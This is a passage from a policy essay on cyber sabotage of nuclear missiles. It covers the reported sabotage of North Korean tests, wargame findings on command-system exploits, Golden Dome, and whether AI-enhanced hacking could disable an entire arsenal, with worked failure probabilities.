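Sabotage works very well against a target that hardly suspects it, but a target that is certain of it doubles every reading to correct for it and behaves as if sabotage didn't exist. If the attacker then stopped to save money, the target would still double its readings. It would mistake a true 20% chance of success for 40% and carry on with a project that it would otherwise have dropped. So the attacker has to keep paying for sabotage just to keep the target behaving as it would have if the sabotage had never begun.

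The formula probably overstates the benefit, because it holds *p* fixed whatever the reading, while a bad reading should make the target more suspicious. If all values of *b* are equally likely initially, allowing for this makes sabotage less effective at every level of suspicion below certainty.

Vićić and colleagues thought North Korea fitted their prediction. Before Stuxnet was discovered, Iran fired scientists when its centrifuges kept breaking, whereas Kim built apartment towers for his rocket scientists and gave at least one a piggyback ride. We would expect this from a leader who blamed the Americans for his failures. But their model also allows a simpler explanation. If Kim thinks his survival depends on the missiles, *V* is enormous, and he would carry on even with a very small chance of success. Vićić and colleagues also stressed that the existence of the American operation was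 "highly uncertain". Their model covers the decision to abandon a weapon, not to use one.

### What players did with a secret way in

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came closer to testing the fears about a crisis. Between 2018 and 2020 they ran wargames with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included students, military officers, technologists and nuclear experts, and 71% were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country disputing a border region with an equally strong neighbour.

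The organisers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some had an "exploit", a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that was very likely to stop the neighbour from launching. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning they learned that the neighbour had such a way into their own system. The other teams had both or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, in which the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In the second, which 97 teams played, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

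| What the team had | Teams in the second scenario | Share using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | 0% |

These percentages come to about eight teams. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had an exploit is about 0.4%, but the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be luck.

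The results support the part of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about the attacker. Most teams with an exploit used it in the second scenario, often together with plans for air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Players were also overconfident, tending to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability even though the organisers had described both in almost the same uncertain terms. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their second-scenario plans.

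There was much less evidence for "use it or lose it." No team's written plan cited fear of a vulnerability as a reason to use nuclear weapons, and many players said this fear had held them back. One said "we didn't think we'd be able to" launch. But some teams responded by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automating retaliation. This is close to what The Diplomat warned Kim might do, and it makes an accidental launch more likely.

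The games didn't measure how likely nuclear war is, and none of them involved sabotaging a missile test. Each team made one set of decisions per scenario, with no live opponent to respond, so two sides never misjudged each other. The organisers told vulnerable teams about the danger, so the games didn't test how an unsuspecting target would behave. The two countries in the games were equals, each with bombers and nuclear missiles on land and at sea, but North Korea is far weaker than the United States and might be more afraid of losing its few ICBMs. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect they could rule out weaker ones.

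### From the 2019 review to Golden Dome

American policy has moved towards the use that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most. In its 2019 review, the Office of the Secretary of Defense included three means of missile defence: interceptors, passive measures such as hardening bases, and "attack operations" to "degrade, disrupt, or destroy" an enemy's missiles before launch. Congress had already approved more than $700 million in 2017 and 2018 for finding and destroying North Korea's mobile missiles and for other regional operations. Under the review, the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against the much larger Russian and Chinese arsenals.

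The Pentagon listed mainly surveillance, fast targeting and long-range strikes as the capabilities for these operations, though the word "disrupt" leaves room for cyberattack. It also said that the attacks would come only after deterrence had failed and a conflict had begun. That limit means less for malware than for bombs, because hackers usually have to break in months or years ahead. The intrusion that could alarm an enemy would therefore happen in peacetime.

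President Trump went further on 27 January 2025. His executive order, the White House's *Iron Dome for America* (2025), called for a national missile shield, which his administration later renamed Golden Dome. The order also called for capabilities to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch and in the boost phase", and for non-kinetic capabilities to support the interceptors, according to The War Zone's *Weaponizing Space Key To Trump's Iron Dome Missile Defense Shield Vision*. Unlike the 2019 policy, it was also meant to defend against Russian and Chinese missiles.

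On 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising in their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They complained that it would spur the development of kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for the "left-of-launch defeat" of missiles. They feared that the United States could strike first and then use its defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". In *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, Liang (2025) read this as an accusation that Washington was deliberately seeking a first-strike capability.

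Russia and China both have an interest in keeping American defences weak, and Russia has 68 nuclear-armed interceptors of its own around Moscow, according to the 2019 review. But they reason as the Pentagon does, that every missile disabled on the ground is one fewer to intercept. The threat to Russia is distant, because the New START treaty allowed it 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and an attacker would have to disable more than 98% of them before today's 44 interceptors could engage the rest. China has more reason to worry because it has fewer warheads, and Golden Dome would add many more interceptors.

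Russia and China criticised Golden Dome again after Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Beijing in May 2026, as The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reported. Their 2025 statement called for a treaty against weapons in space but proposed no ban on hacking missiles or nuclear command systems. Gartzke and Lindsay thought such a ban would be very hard to enforce, because a country can't easily show that it has no malware hidden in someone else's network.

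## Whether AI could disable a whole nuclear arsenal

If American hackers wrecked North Korea's missile tests a decade ago, much better hackers using AI might one day stop every missile a country owns. Some writers assume the hackers did wreck the tests. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a 2026 article on AI in the American nuclear forces, says, without offering evidence, that attacking missiles before launch "proved effective" against North Korean tests under Obama.

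CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, an essay on hacking and deterrence, is more careful. It reports a belief that American cyberattacks on North Korea succeeded, but grants there is "no concrete evidence" that they caused the failed tests. It also dates the attacks to 2017, a year after the Musudan failures. Like Chatham House, it argues that doubt alone is destabilising. But whether AI could disarm a country depends on how well such cyberattacks work.

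The fuller arguments about AI and disarming strikes rest on submarines, bunkers and budgets, and leave the North Korean tests out.

### The argument that AI could do it

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). No such swarm exists. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considered a version in which the drones jam the launch mechanisms with small explosions, and thought dozens of warheads might still survive.

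Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide variety of mental tasks, might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase sounds closer to the North Korean case, and in nuclear strategy a "splendid" first strike is a disarming one. But *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes a strike that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", so the enemy couldn't hack back but would still have its missiles.

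CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* proposes using AI in left-of-launch operations. AI would search surveillance data for likely launch sites, predict the enemy's moves and help commanders act before the enemy launches its missiles. These operations would include hacking, electronic warfare and air strikes, and the paper treats them as a possible alternative to interceptors. It also warns that removing people from the decisions could lead to miscalculation or unintended escalation.

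The US already buys AI for prediction. Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions with one of its AI products in 2023, and 25,000 were accurate, according to The New Republic. It also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. A 78% success rate is a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power, though it may be good enough for deciding where to point a satellite.

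*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed argument. It lists what an attacker would have to do more or less at once. The attacker must destroy the enemy's silos, submarines and mobile launchers, intercept whatever survives, and prevent "launch on warning", in which the enemy fires as soon as it detects incoming missiles. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all this is physically possible but has always cost too much.

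AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles has the financial advantage. That advantage would shift to the country building interceptors if AI did most of the engineering and brought the cost of an interceptor down to $100,000. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

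Pimpale's own figures make that look optimistic. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, producing and delivering what they sell takes up 31 to 51% of spending, and research and overheads take up the rest. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reduce them by a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. He expects large savings in production too, partly because suppliers build their own research costs into the price of parts. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

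Hacking plays only a small part in Pimpale's plan. He thinks it "unlikely" that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, though AI might find flaws that could be used to confuse the enemy, slow its response or make it distrust its own sensors. His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains that the plan depends on missile defence because some weapons would probably survive any first strike.

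He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, most of which would be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of missiles, destroying 50 fired together would take more than 80,000.

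### What AI hackers can do now

AI models have quickly become better at hacking since Aschenbrenner wrote. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

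In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose sharply after its release, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a heavily audited program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos 5, released in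 June, was modestly better at cyber tasks.

These abilities carry over only partly to missiles. Several of the exploit tests use Linux or the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, software that anyone can download and study, and give the model a description of the flaw. AISI's simulated attacks start with the AI already on the target's network. Even if AI wrote exploits faster, an attacker would still have to obtain a North Korean missile's guidance software and find a way in, the problems Schiller and Hayes raised.

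AI would help much more if spies had stolen the software, or if the missile contained a commercial component that the Americans could buy and take apart. Curl's clean result wouldn't reassure North Korea, because programmers have spent years looking for flaws in curl, while few people outside North Korea can have examined its missile software.

### Redundancy, detection and the missing test

In a March 2026 episode of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued against the idea that AI could disable a whole nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control, but also the hardest to assess.

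He saw several obstacles. Nuclear states run many backup systems on different frequencies and with different software, and some may not be digital. The American command system alone has more than 150 parts. Hackers would probably need to stay inside such a network for a long time, and if the target found them, it might think a nuclear attack was coming. For the same reason, they couldn't test their malware on the real network. They would have to test it on a model, which could be only as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system.

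The North Korean case bears directly on this last problem, though Winter-Levy and Lalwani did not mention the case. A test launch was a better trial than the rehearsals for Stuxnet because it offered a chance to attack the actual missile and watch what happened. Yet American officials reportedly could hardly tell whether they had caused any of the failures, and a president would learn even less from a simulation.

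Cutting off an enemy's leaders from their forces might not prevent retaliation. If the commander of a British missile submarine concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens a letter from the prime minister that may order him to fire back. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack wiped out the leadership. Winter-Levy thought hacking might be more useful for delaying the enemy's response while other forces hunted for launchers and submarines.

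Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that nobody can hack nuclear weapons directly because the weapons are not connected to any network. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers, and missiles can still fly with technology much like that of the 1950s. Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders.

Taken literally, the claim about hacking is too strong, since Natanz also had an air gap and Stuxnet still got in. The political scientist Alex Weisiger makes a better version of the argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), writing that AGI would have "no reliable way" around an air gap. Reliability matters more for a disarming strike than for spying, because a spy who fails can try again the next year, while the strike has to work the first time.

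The protection old technology provides is also weakening. CSIS gives the example of France's Rafale F4, a nuclear-capable aircraft that will depend heavily on networks.

### If rivals had no time to adapt

The case against relies heavily on the target noticing the danger and responding to it. Lalwani accepted that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus". According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether one country can turn AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. He cited a Cold War precedent in which the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s, and for a time the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

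An advantage in software would be harder to notice than one in hardware. A rival can see thousands of new satellites, but it can't easily tell whether the Americans have hidden malware in its systems or become much better at analysing data they already collect.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three people connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains that catching up could be slow because even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years. On that timeline, a rival that had to rebuild its arsenal to stay safe would finish too late.

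But some of the best countermeasures don't require new weapons. A country can hang nets over roads, build decoy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Its leaders can also sign an order allowing officers to fire if they lose contact with the capital. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation is a partial example. Delegating launch authority or automating retaliation makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, as Winter-Levy warned and Goldstein and Salib also did, so a country that preserves its deterrent this way might still be in more danger.

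The attacker also faces delays, because it has to test its systems, rewrite its war plans and persuade a leader to trust them. Faster AI does not by itself speed up any of these steps. Defenders will use AI as well. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon was bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time, which is useful only if the country has strong AI of its own. It concludes that China could probably stay safe, while small nuclear powers are much more exposed. That seems right, so even clear proof that the United States had sabotaged North Korea's missiles would be weak evidence that it could do the same to a stronger nuclear power such as Russia.

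### Fifty missiles

Suppose North Korea builds 50 ICBMs, and sabotage makes each one fail as often as the Musudan did, 88% of the time. This is a generous estimate of what sabotage could do, because it assumes that US sabotage caused every Musudan failure and applies the record of a half-developed missile to a finished force.

If each of 50 missiles had an 88% chance of failing, an average of six would still work. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 50 would fail is 0.88 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.17%.

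| Chance that each missile fails | Missiles still working, on average | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 6 | 0.17% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

To be 95% sure that no missile works, the attacker needs each one to fail 99.9% of the time. The share that work would have to drop from 12 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a more than hundredfold reduction, and the reported sabotage may not have brought down any missiles. Sabotaging tests doesn't require such reliability, because the enemy still loses a missile and some time with each spoiled launch, and a test that succeeds doesn't destroy a city.

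Interceptors would considerably improve the attacker's odds. If six missiles launched successfully, the United States could fire at least seven of its 44 interceptors at each. Even if each interceptor failed 56% of the time, it would have about a 90% chance of stopping all six. Allowing for the possibility that more than six did, the chance of at least one warhead getting through is about 15%. The real risk would probably be higher, because this assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, that interceptors miss independently, and that the United States can divide them perfectly among the missiles.

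Strategists disagree about whether odds like these would have any value. Winter-Levy described one school, dominant among academics, that sees little value in destroying 90% of an arsenal, since the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The other, which has long guided American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. But even a president who held the second view would need a very good reason to accept a 15% chance of losing a city in an avoidable war.

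The weakest assumption in the table is that the missiles fail independently. Fifty missiles running the same guidance software share its flaws. Suppose one piece of malware either disables all of them or does nothing, and works 88% of the time. The average number of working missiles is still six, but the chance that none works rises from 0.17% to 88%. The other 12% of the time, all 50 work. This is the best argument that AI could disable a whole arsenal, because a single exploit might be enough.

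The obvious defence is to have several types of missile. If each type required separate malware, the attacker's chance of stopping every missile would fall to 77% with two types and 53% with five. North Korea already has liquid-fuelled and solid-fuelled ICBMs, though they may share some electronics.

The attacker would also have to know that the flaw was present in every missile, including any that engineers had recently repaired or updated. Triggering the malware during a test launch would show that it worked on one missile, but would give North Korea's engineers a reason to look for it in the other 49.
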